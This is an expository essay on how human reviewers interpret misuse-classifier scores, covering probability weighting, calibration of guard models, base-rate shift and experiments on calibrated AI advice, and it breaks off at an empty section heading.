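*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* proves that when we have only a calibrated score, the cost-based threshold gives the best policy. Here that means dismissing the two lower groups and escalating the two upper ones, for a total cost of 2,720.

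The distorted reviewer, with a threshold of 4.0%, also escalates the 2,000 flags scored 6%. This finds another 120 cases of misuse but sends 1,880 innocent users' flags to a specialist. The total cost rises to 3,520, and the specialists' workload doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 flags.

Without the scores, the best policy is to escalate every flag, because 10.8% of them are misuse, slightly above the threshold. That policy produces a total loss of 8,920. The scores reduce a perfect reviewer's loss by 6,200, and the distortion eliminates 800 of that reduction, or about 13%.

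The 13% says as much about the queue as about the reviewer, as two small changes show:

| Queue | Best policy | Distorted reviewer | Best policy without scores | Share of the scores' value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,720 | 3,520 | 8,920 | 13% |
| The 2,000 flags at 6% are at 3% instead | 2,180 | 2,180 | 8,980 | 0% |
| The 6,000 flags at 1% are at 5% instead | 4,880 | 8,680 | 8,680 | 100% |

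In the second queue, no flag scores between 4.0% and 10%, so the distortion is harmless. In the third, every flag scores above 4.0%, so the reviewer escalates all of them, which would also be the sensible policy without a classifier.

For a flag scored $p$ inside the gap, the mistake adds an expected loss of $(1-p)-9p$, or $1-10p$. That is 0.6 units near 4% but only 0.1 at 9%, so mistakes on flags just under the correct threshold hardly matter. A company worried about this problem can check whether it has many flags scored at about 4% to 6%.

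The same thing can happen at the top of the scale. Suppose the company uses the original queue to decide on account closures, a wrongful closure is nine times as bad as a miss, and the top 500 flags score 95%. The correct threshold is 90%, so the reviewer should close those 500 accounts. A reviewer with a threshold of 96.0% closes none, and the scores are again worth nothing. But with the value exponent of 0.88, the threshold is 94.3% and the reviewer gets every decision right. When so many flags share one score, the outcome can depend on the value exponent, which nobody has measured in reviewers.

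Differences in γ between reviewers also affect the expected cost. In the original queue, anyone with a γ above about 0.80 makes no mistakes, and anyone with a γ below about 0.48 escalates everything. If half the flags go to undistorted reviewers and half to reviewers with a γ of 0.45, the expected cost is 5,820. That is far higher than for a team in which everyone has a γ of 0.69, even though the mixed team's average γ is closer to 1. A mixed team seems more realistic than a uniform one, given how much Gonzalez and Wu's participants differed.

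### Why the order of the queue survives

If a weighting function always rises with probability, a flag with a higher score also gets a higher decision weight. A reviewer who distorts every score this way would still rank the flags in order of their scores. If a team has time for only the 500 highest-scoring flags each day, it will open the same 500 with or without the distortion.

Nizri and colleagues note that the 1992 function increases over its whole range only when γ is above 0.279. Below that, a higher score can get a lower weight. This reversal doesn't affect a reviewer who weighs two possible losses, because that choice depends on the odds raised to the power γ, which rise with the score for any positive γ.

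But weighting preserves the order of flags only if they all have the same stakes. Suppose one flag has a 5% chance of involving 20 units of harm, and another has a 40% chance of involving 4 units. The expected harms are 1.0 and 1.6, so the second flag should be reviewed first. With the 1992 weights for losses, a reviewer would perceive these harms as 2.2 and 1.6. A reviewer who picks flags by hand could therefore review them in the wrong order, putting rare disasters ahead of common, moderate harms.

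A reviewer who distorts probabilities may be one who shouldn't use a threshold at all. Nadendla, Brahma and Varshney (2016), in *Towards the Design of Prospect-Theory based Human Decision Rules for Hypothesis Testing*, model a person who chooses a policy for a whole stream of cases and distorts the overall probability of each outcome. They conclude that some people, for whom every outcome feels like a loss, would give the same answer whatever the evidence. This can't be true in general, because their proof allows a weighting function with no distortion, and an undistorted person does use the evidence.

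Gezici and Varshney (2018), in *On the Optimality of Likelihood Ratio Test*, find that a single cut-off on the strength of the evidence is not always the best rule in this kind of model. But their example sets the curvature parameter at 2, which makes people underweight small probabilities, whereas studies usually find that people overweight them. It also assigns a loss to correct decisions. If correct decisions carry no loss, as in the queue above, reducing false alarms or misses is an improvement under any rising weighting function, so a cut-off still works.

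### When the reviewer also reads the conversation

Most reviewers have more than a number. Let $s$ be the score, and let $L$ be how many times more common the content of the conversation is in misuse than in innocent use, among flags with that score. If $P$ is the updated probability of misuse, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\ln L.$$

On this scale, the score is one term added to the rest of the evidence. Prior probabilities play a similar role in signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell signals from noise. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that the effects of the prior odds and the payoffs add together to set the ideal cut-off.

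Now suppose the reviewer distorts the printed score but reads the conversation correctly. The first term shrinks:

$$\gamma\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\ln L.$$

If the score is 0.2 and the conversation is three times as common in misuse as in innocent use, the probability of misuse should be 43%, as before. With γ at 0.69, the reviewer acts as if it were 54%, and so takes the wrong action if the threshold is 50%.

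For any given score, the distortion has the same effect as adding evidence that doesn't exist. At 0.05, it is equivalent to finding something 2.5 times as common in misuse as in innocent use, and at 0.01, about four times as common. Above 0.5, the distortion favours the user. Suppose a flag scores 0.95, but the conversation contains an innocent explanation that divides the odds of misuse by five. The probability of misuse should then be 79%, but the reviewer acts as if it were 60%.

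Probability weighting can also change how a reviewer ranks flags. If one flag scores 0.05 and its content is six times as common in misuse, the correct probability is 24%. If another scores 0.2 and its content is 1.5 times as common in misuse, the correct probability is 27%. A reviewer who distorts the scores treats these as 44% and 37%, and ranks the flags in the wrong order. The distortion shrinks the differences between scores, which gives too much influence to whatever the reviewer happened to notice in the text.

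Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's probabilities for various diseases. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' average performance. Performance improved when the AI's predictions were confident but worsened when they were uncertain. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give too little weight to the AI's prediction and treat it as independent of their own reading, even though both come partly from the same image.

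The radiologists' results support the idea that reviewers underweight a classifier's score, but they aren't evidence that probability weighting makes low scores too alarming. The two distortions can have opposite effects. Someone who underweights a classifier stays too close to their estimate without it, while someone who follows the 1992 weighting function moves towards 50%. Suppose that 2% of flags are misuse and one of them scores 0.05. With a factor of 0.69 in both cases, a reviewer who underweights the classifier treats the flag as about 4% likely to be misuse, and one who applies probability weighting treats it as about 12%. If the threshold is 10%, the first reviewer dismisses the flag and the second acts on it.

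Overconfidence can also make a reviewer seem to neglect the score. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true using calibrated AI probabilities. They responded too little to the AI, almost entirely because they trusted their own reading too much. In the formula, overconfidence multiplies the content term by more than one and leaves the score unchanged.

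When both mistakes are equally bad, as in that experiment, shrinking the score by a factor of 0.69 leads to the same decisions as enlarging the content term by 1/0.69. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could separate the explanations because they also had people's reported probabilities. When one mistake is worse than the other, decisions alone can reveal the difference. For example, if a flag is scored 0.05, the threshold for acting is 10%, and the conversation is no evidence either way, an overconfident reviewer correctly dismisses the flag because there is no evidence to overweight. A reviewer who distorts the score acts on it.

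Even a reviewer who doesn't distort probabilities may struggle to judge $L$, since it depends on what the classifier has already taken into account. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game with an AI's help. The AI was more useful when its confidence aligned better with the players' own. Adjusting the AI's confidence so that it was also calibrated among cases where players felt similarly sure improved both the alignment and the results. This suggests checking whether a misuse score of 0.2 still corresponds to a 20% chance of misuse among the flags that reviewers find suspicious.

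The additive formula may not describe people accurately. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely the person in each was to be over 21. They then saw an AI assistant's judgement, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident first judgement and hardly at all when it confirmed one. A log-odds model, which predicts the largest changes for people who start near 50%, fitted worse than two rival models.

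The participants saw a verdict without a probability, so the result may not apply to numerical scores. If it does, the order in which a review tool shows the conversation and the score could matter. A reviewer who reads a conversation, feels almost sure it is innocent and then sees a high score may change their mind by more than the formula predicts.

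## How well calibrated are misuse scores in working queues?

The calculations so far assume that 5% of the flags scored 0.05 are misuse. A company can check this on test data before it launches a classifier, but scores that pass the check can still be badly wrong in a live queue. In that case, a reviewer may be right to distrust them.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 100,000 items, of which 10,000 are misuse. The classifier gives a score of 0.5 to 900 of the misuse items and 900 of the innocent ones, so that score is calibrated. The company then runs the classifier on a platform where only 1% of items are misuse. If the classifier treats each kind of content as before, it still gives a score of 0.5 to 9% of the misuse items and 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 items, that is 90 misuse items and 990 innocent ones. An item with a score of 0.5 now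 has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being misuse, or about 8%.

For any score $s$, Bayes' rule gives the probability $p$ in the live stream:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that assess the risk of mass shootings, uses an equivalent rule from Saerens and colleagues (2002). In the example, the correction divides each score's odds by 11, which subtracts about 2.4 from its log-odds.

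| Score, calibrated where 10% of items are misuse | Probability of misuse where 1% are |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 2.2% |
| 0.50 | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If the correct threshold for acting is a 10% chance of misuse, a reviewer should leave alone any flag with a printed score below 0.55, but a reviewer who believes the printed scores will act on every flag above 0.10.

Sending only high-scoring items to reviewers doesn't cause this problem, because the items scored 0.5 are the same ones either way. Selecting items by some other signal can cause it. If hash matching removes known abuse images before the classifier runs, the remaining images with a given score are less likely to be abusive than they would be in a test set that included the known ones. User reports may have the opposite effect, since people are more likely to report content that breaks the rules.

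The correction is easy once the company knows the live base rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which covers medical cases, uses a labelled sample from the new setting and shifts all the log-odds by the constant that makes the average score match the observed rate. The company can also estimate the new base rate from the scores without labels. But *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that this may not work if the model was already miscalibrated, and that a score of exactly zero stays at zero after any such correction.

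Even knowing the true base rate may not be enough. On one data source in *MASH-Bench*, the classifier correctly identified none of the cases in the highest risk category. Correcting for the true rates didn't help, because the scores contained no information that could separate those cases from the rest.

### When users and labels change

The formula above assumes that misuse looks the same in both settings and differs only in how common it is. Users can break this assumption by changing how they write. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to keep toxicity classifiers up to date, points out that coded harmful language can spread while the overall mix of text barely changes.

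A check that averages over all conversations with the same score can easily miss a small group whose scores are far too low. For example, 10,000 conversations might all score 0.02, with 100 of them containing a new code word. If half of those 100 and 2% of the other 9,900 are misuse, the whole group contains 248 cases, or 2.5%. The score looks nearly right for the whole group, but it is 25 times too low for conversations with the code word. A reviewer who knows the code word should ignore the score in those conversations.

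The labels can also be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags scored 0.05 are misuse, and reviewers confirm all 50 but also act against 60 innocent users. If the company counts every action as a confirmed case, its recorded misuse rate will be 11%. An engineer who recalibrates the classifier to those records will raise the score to 0.11. The new score would match the reviewers' decisions but be more than twice the true rate.

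Probability weighting could produce this error, because it affects what reviewers do more than what they believe. A company can reduce the risk by recording whether the reviewer thinks an item is misuse separately from what the reviewer does about it. Misuse that scores too low to raise a flag will still be missing from the records unless the company also labels a random sample of unflagged items.

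OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuous loop of this general kind for the company's moderation model, combining real-world data with expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning, which picks the examples whose labels should improve the model most. Expert annotation should produce better labels than a log of enforcement actions. But active learning and synthetic examples make the training data differ from live traffic, so the model may learn the wrong base rate unless someone corrects for it afterwards.

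### What do providers publish?

The same document gives the model's AUPRC for 13 categories of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks items, and the document doesn't report calibration. The evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024, and the reported test set contains only public data. AUPRC also depends on how common each category is in the test set, so these figures are a poor guide even to the model's ranking in a particular live queue.

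OpenAI called the scores calibrated in its 2024 launch post but gave no calibration figure for the new model or the one it replaced. Developers who want to check will have to label a sample of their own traffic and compare the labels with the scores.

OpenAI (2026) published much more about its image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the *OpenAI CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*. The card has sections on precision in live use, performance across demographic groups and tests by partner companies. None of its section headings mentions calibration, so it doesn't appear to report a calibration measure.

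OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. If 52 flags now contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, and reviewers would see far fewer innocent images. But the comparison doesn't give the precision itself, which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%.

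Two of the partners' results are closer to what a reviewer needs to know. Reviewers at fal, a company that tested the classifier early, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The reported figures don't include the average score of those flags, so the 72% could reflect good calibration (if the average was 0.72) or overconfidence (if it was 0.9). At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which is even harder to interpret because a reviewer can find a violation without banning anyone.

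The card also reports a large gap in recall between racial groups. In its test set, the main detection signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set is realistic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

A gap in recall isn't the same as a gap in calibration. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 images from each of two groups, 100 of them abusive in each group, and the company flags any image that scores above 0.5.

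| | Images scored 0.90 | Abusive images among them | Score of the remaining images | Abusive images among them | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 90 | 0.011 | 10 | 90% |
| Group B | 70 | 63 | 0.040 | 37 | 63% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, so a reviewer should trust a flag scored 0.90 equally in either. The classifier is only worse at separating abusive images from innocent ones in group B. Alternatively, the remaining images in group B might also have scored 0.011, in which case the group's scores would be miscalibrated as well. OpenAI would have to compare scores with outcomes within each group to tell these cases apart. Reviewers can't fix the gap in recall by reading scores differently, because they never see the missed images.

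OpenAI is still unusually open for this field. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (April 2026) counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse material and found that developers published little standardised information about any of them. They argue that teams therefore set thresholds incorrectly and send human reviewers to the wrong cases.

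François and colleagues also report that some developers train these classifiers on confirmed abuse material, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. A company buying a tool typically can't find out which method it uses. A score based on nudity and age could be accurate about both without being the probability of abuse, much like the violence score for the war film.

### How overconfident are the models that researchers can test?

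Most measurements come from open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, and 400 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

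ECE can be low even when misuse scores are wrong in ways that matter a lot to reviewers. Studies of moderation models usually measure confidence in whichever answer the model chose, so a misuse score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence that an item is safe and goes in the same bin as a misuse score of 0.95. Suppose a model scores half its items 0.05 and half 0.95, and that 10% of the low-scoring items and all of the high-scoring ones are misuse. The model is right 95% of the time, so its ECE is zero, even though the misuse rate among the low-scoring items is twice what their score suggests.

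Two other common measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, compare each item's predicted probability with its actual outcome. The Brier score averages the squared differences, while negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Both also improve when a model better separates good items from bad, so neither measures calibration alone.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe prompts or responses. The models' average expected calibration error ranged from 14% to 29% across seven sets of prompts and from 11% to 28% across four sets of responses. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

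Calibration was much worse on prompts that used jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The six models that could check prompts had expected calibration errors of 35% to 69% on them. This is worrying for misuse review because the people a company most wants to catch have the strongest reasons to disguise what they're doing. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

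More recently, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found the same general pattern in six general-purpose open models asked to judge about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from 13% to 37%. Four dedicated guard models averaged about 13% on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

A model with low ECE can still be a poor moderator. The general-purpose model with nearly the lowest ECE in Hu's study missed 54% of the harmful items. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found a milder mismatch between calibration and performance. Qwen3Guard ranked items best of all the models they tested, but its ECE was 13.8%, compared with 8.8% for their own model, LLaDA-Guard.

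LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a piece of text. Lek and colleagues turn that comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe content are equally common. If the comparison were perfect, a score of 0.9 in a stream with 1% misuse would mean only about an 8% probability of misuse. Half of Hu's test set is also harmful, as is roughly half of many benchmarks, so a model that looks calibrated on it could still raise far too many alarms in ordinary traffic.

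### How far can a company repair the scores?

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls all scores towards 50%. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. Changing $T$ does not alter the order of the items or any decision made at a cut-off of 0.5.

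Hu found that the best temperatures for the six general-purpose models were between 2.7 and 9.0. Even the lowest of these, 2.7, changes a score of 0.9 to 0.69 and a score of 0.05 to 0.25. Choosing one temperature for each model reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Liu and colleagues saw much smaller gains. Temperature scaling reduced Llama-Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% and left Llama-Guard3's unchanged at 16.1%. Temperature scaling also raised the average ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

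The most likely reason for the difference is the data used to choose the temperatures. Hu chose them on half of the items and tested them on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of content. Liu and colleagues chose them on one benchmark and applied them to the rest. When they used 100 examples from the same dataset as the test, the temperatures worked better. Even a vendor's carefully chosen temperature may not suit a different platform, so a company should choose its own using recent items from its queue and expect to repeat the process.

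Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in the base rate. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, but in the base-rate example it should have become 8%. Platt scaling, an older method, can both rescale scores and correct for the base rate because it adds a constant as well as changing the slope. If a model has a temperature of 2.7 on balanced data, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 69% probability of misuse on that data, but about 20% in a stream where 10% of items are misuse.

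Some scores cannot be recalibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that reasons before answering. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Temperature scaling cannot spread out such scores, and a reviewer who sees 1.00 on nearly every flag cannot use the score to tell strong cases from weak ones.

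Developers may also make scores deliberately cautious. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard model with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence, because human reviewers can handle the cases where the model is too unsure. That makes sense for automatic decisions, but any scores that reviewers see may be too close to the middle, and probability weighting would lead reviewers to treat them as even closer.

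### Is the reviewer distorting the score or correcting it?

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the log-odds version of probability weighting, with $1/T$ in place of γ. A reviewer with a γ of 0.69 treats a score of 0.9 as 82% and a score of 0.05 as about 12%. So does a reviewer who doesn't distort probabilities but knows that the classifier is overconfident and needs a temperature of 1.45. Both would make the same decisions at every score and threshold, so we couldn't distinguish them by their decisions, however many we observed.

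The distorted reviewer may even do better than one who takes the score literally. Suppose the correct threshold for closing an account is 85%, and a flag scores 0.9 on a classifier that needs a temperature of 2.7. The true probability is 69%, so the account should stay open. The literal reviewer closes it, but the distorted reviewer treats the score as 82% and leaves it open. All the temperatures in Hu's study were well above 1.45, so a reviewer with the average distortion from the 1992 experiment would still trust those models too much, and teaching that reviewer to take scores literally would make this worse.

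Correcting for a lower base rate lowers every score, so a reviewer who does this should be less alarmed by both 0.9 and 0.05. Probability weighting lowers the 0.9 but raises the 0.05. If a team discounts high scores and overreacts to low ones, a changed base rate can't be the whole explanation, but probability weighting or an overconfident classifier could be.

To tell those two apart, the company needs to know how often flags with each score really are misuse. Experienced staff could label a random sample from a narrow band of scores without seeing the score or the original decision. Among 300 flags scored around 0.05, a calibrated classifier should produce about 15 cases of misuse, give or take eight. If the true rate were 11%, the same as the 1992 decision weight, there should be about 33. A reviewer who acts as if the rate were 11% is distorting the score if the labellers find about 15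 cases, and reading it correctly if they find about 33.

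## Does calibrating the score change what people do with it?

Recalibrating a classifier gives reviewers a more accurate number, but they may go on acting as before. Nizri and colleagues tested this by showing 325 people a classifier's probabilities for rain or loan repayment, with or without calibration. For some participants, they also applied an inverse-weighting correction, which changes the displayed probability so that the weight people give it in decisions should equal the calibrated probability. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the system displays an 80% chance as 90%.

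Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the scores, but calibration plus the correction made a significant difference. Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibration isn't enough on its own. But they measured success with a correlation, which calibration can leave unchanged even when it greatly improves decisions.

### The rain and loan experiments

In the rain experiment, 150 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, imagined planning an outdoor activity in a place and season where it rains on about half the days. They saw a neural network's probability of rain, based on real Australian weather records, and rated how likely they were to cancel, from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether it had rained. On a third screen, they had to recall the forecast and the outcome, which kept them from clicking through without reading.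 They then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Each person did this for 20 days and received $1 regardless of their answers.

In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as bank loan officers. They read about the borrower and the loan, rated how likely they were to approve it, then saw the network's probability of repayment and could revise the rating. This time their decisions affected their pay. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if the borrower defaulted, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. A 1 paid the opposite of a 5, a 2 paid the opposite of a 4, and a 3 paid nothing. Participants earned an average of 31 cents over 20 loans, on top of a base payment of $2.

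Each participant saw only one of five displays:

- the network's raw scores
- scores calibrated by isotonic regression, a method that fits observed frequencies to the scores while preserving their order
- calibrated scores with the inverse-weighting correction
- raw scores with the same correction
- numbers like those in the corrected calibrated display, but followed by outcomes chosen at random

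Calibration cut the network's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and left its accuracy at about 80% in both.

Nizri and colleagues then computed the correlation between predictions and ratings for each participant and averaged it within each group. Calibration alone raised this average slightly in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task. Calibrated scores with the correction produced the highest average correlation in both tasks. Their lead was statistically significant over all four other displays in the rain task, and over all but the corrected raw scores in the loan task.

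The loan result leaves it unclear whether calibrating the scores before correcting them helped. Correcting raw scores improved results only negligibly, but with 35 people per display, the experiment also couldn't establish a difference between corrected raw scores and corrected calibrated ones. In a shorter version presented at a 2026 conference, Nizri and colleagues make the narrower claim that the corrected calibrated display did significantly better than the displays without the correction.

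Trust ratings didn't follow the same pattern. People trusted the system with random outcomes least, but their trust in the other four did not differ significantly. A company that surveyed its reviewers about a new display might therefore find no change in trust even if the display had changed their behaviour.

### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation measures how consistently ratings rise with the score. It doesn't measure whether the ratings are right.

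If a classifier scores every flag nine points too high, and a reviewer rates each flag exactly in proportion to the displayed score, the correlation between score and rating is 1. It is still 1 after the company subtracts the nine points. But suppose the threshold for acting is 10%. Before the correction, a flag with a true probability of 5% was displayed as 14%, so the reviewer would have acted on it. After the correction, the reviewer leaves that user alone. Calibration has prevented a wrongful action without changing the correlation. The near-zero effect of calibration in the two experiments is therefore roughly what we should expect even if calibration is very useful.

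Under the loan task's pay rules, ratings that correlate more strongly with the score can reflect worse decisions. Suppose the calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the participant has no other information. The best-paid strategy is to answer 5 whenever repayment is more likely than default and 1 otherwise, which earns an expected $1.00 over 20 loans. Someone who matches the rating to the score, with 2 for scores near 25%, 4 for scores near 75% and so on, can expect about $0.69. Yet the lower-paid strategy has a correlation of 0.97 with the score, compared with 0.87 for the better-paid one.

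We would learn much more about the value of calibration by comparing bonuses between the displays, because bonuses directly measure decision quality. But Nizri and colleagues report only one average bonus for all 175 participants.

The rain task doesn't allow such a comparison because it has no right answers. At a 40% chance of rain, people can sensibly choose either to cancel a picnic or to take an umbrella.

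### Did the correction undo a distortion?

If people weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, the correction should make the relation between score and action more linear. It could raise the correlation only slightly, because the weighting curve is already close to a straight line. With γ at 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used, the correlation between evenly spaced probabilities and their decision weights is about 0.99. Even a perfect correction could add only about 0.01 for someone who applied the curve without random variation.

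A simpler possible explanation for the higher correlation is that the correction spreads out the numbers on the screen. It pushes most of them towards 0% or 100%, so people's random variation from one rating to the next matters less.

To see how large this effect might be, suppose people see scores of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often. Their ratings rise by four points as the weight they give the score goes from 0 to 1, with random variation that has a standard deviation of one point. If we ignore the ends of the rating scale, the correlations between displayed score and rating are as follows:

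| | Calibrated scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Person who takes the numbers literally | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Person who weights them with γ = 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The correction raises the correlation for both people, although only one of them distorts probabilities. It misleads the other, who takes scores literally and so believes the displayed 82% when the calibrated score is 70%. A higher correlation is therefore weak evidence that the participants had been distorting the scores, and no evidence that they made better decisions.

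The display with random outcomes addresses part of this objection. Participants in that group saw the same sort of stretched numbers, but what the weather or the borrower did was unrelated to the forecast, and the correlation was significantly lower. Stretched numbers alone therefore don't make people follow a useless forecast. But the objection is that stretching a *useful* forecast raises the correlation, whatever the shape of people's weighting curve. The random display can't test that, because it and the corrected calibrated display both used stretched numbers and differed only in whether the forecasts were useful.

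A better test would compare the correction with another display that stretches the scores by the same amount but follows a different curve. The exact inverse of the 1992 function raises 70% by about 12 points and lowers 30% by only 4. The other display could raise 70% and lower 30% by 8 points each. If people still made better decisions with the prospect theory version, the shape of its curve would explain the difference.

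Nizri and colleagues cite a study that supports the simpler explanation. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. Exaggerating an AI's confidence can apparently help people use its advice even when the exaggeration isn't based on a weighting function.

### A correction that passes 100%

The 1992 weighting function has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

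$$w^{-1}(p)\approx\frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\left(p^{1/\gamma}+(1-p)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

They report an average error of just under one percentage point over the whole range. But the error is concentrated at the top, as we can see by solving the original function numerically with γ at 0.71:

| Calibrated probability | Exact inverse | Approximate inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
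| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 100.7% |

Above about 90.6%, the approximate formula gives more than 100%, and Nizri and colleagues don't explain how they displayed such values. The obvious fix, capping them at 100%, would make flags with a 91% and a 99% chance of misuse both look certain. Of 1,000 flags at 91%, about 90 would belong to innocent users, and the reviewer would see no sign of doubt about any of them. Under prospect theory, certainty has a weight of exactly 1, so the reviewer would now overweight the 91%.

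This flaw is easy to fix, since a computer can find the exact inverse almost instantly. But it makes the experiments harder to interpret, because the participants saw numbers more extreme than prospect theory recommends, and the wider spacing alone could have raised the correlation.

The choice of γ is a further weakness. The value of 0.71 is Rieger, Wang and Hens's estimate for US respondents in their international survey. Their university sample was too young for them to study the effects of age, whereas participants in the rain study were 41 on average. Nizri and colleagues list the borrowed γ among their limitations and suggest estimating it for each domain. They didn't measure any participant's weighting function, so everyone got the same correction regardless of how much they needed.

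Misuse also differs from rain in how common it is. A correlation over forecasts from 0% to 100% depends mostly on whether people tell low scores from high ones. Treating 5% as 11% barely changes the correlation, but that is the error that matters in a queue where most flags score below 10%. The participants were lay people with only a few cents at stake, and Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change when the stakes are high. These two experiments aren't enough to decide whether a review team should adopt the correction.

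### Experiments with right answers

Some years earlier, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had found that following a score did not always mean deciding well. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, they asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each worker could switch to an AI model's. Half also saw how confident the model was, in the form "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. These figures matched the model's real accuracy very closely.

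Workers who saw the confidence figures relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. So the figures had the intended effect on reliance, but they didn't make the final predictions more accurate.

The result is mainly due to the task. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75% of the time, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. The best policy was therefore always to follow the model, so seeing its confidence couldn't improve the workers' decisions. Likewise, a misuse score wouldn't improve decisions in a queue where every flag is above the threshold. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, and it compared calibrated figures with no figures rather than with miscalibrated ones.

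Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to choose the origin of each city photograph from three options, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and a percentage for its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

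People's accuracy improved most when the AI was calibrated. It rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, compared with 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI.

The miscalibration here averaged about ten points, close to the nine points in the raw rain forecasts. An error of this size had little effect in one experiment, when measured as a correlation, but removed roughly 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice in the other. The different measures probably explain much of the contrast, though the tasks differed too. The findings on trust were consistent across the experiments, since people reported trusting the three AIs equally. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

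In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters then understood that the AI was miscalibrated, but participants also trusted its suggestions less and rejected more of the good ones, so their results didn't improve. Telling reviewers that a classifier "runs high" may therefore not be an adequate substitute for calibrating its scores.

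### Labels that point the wrong way

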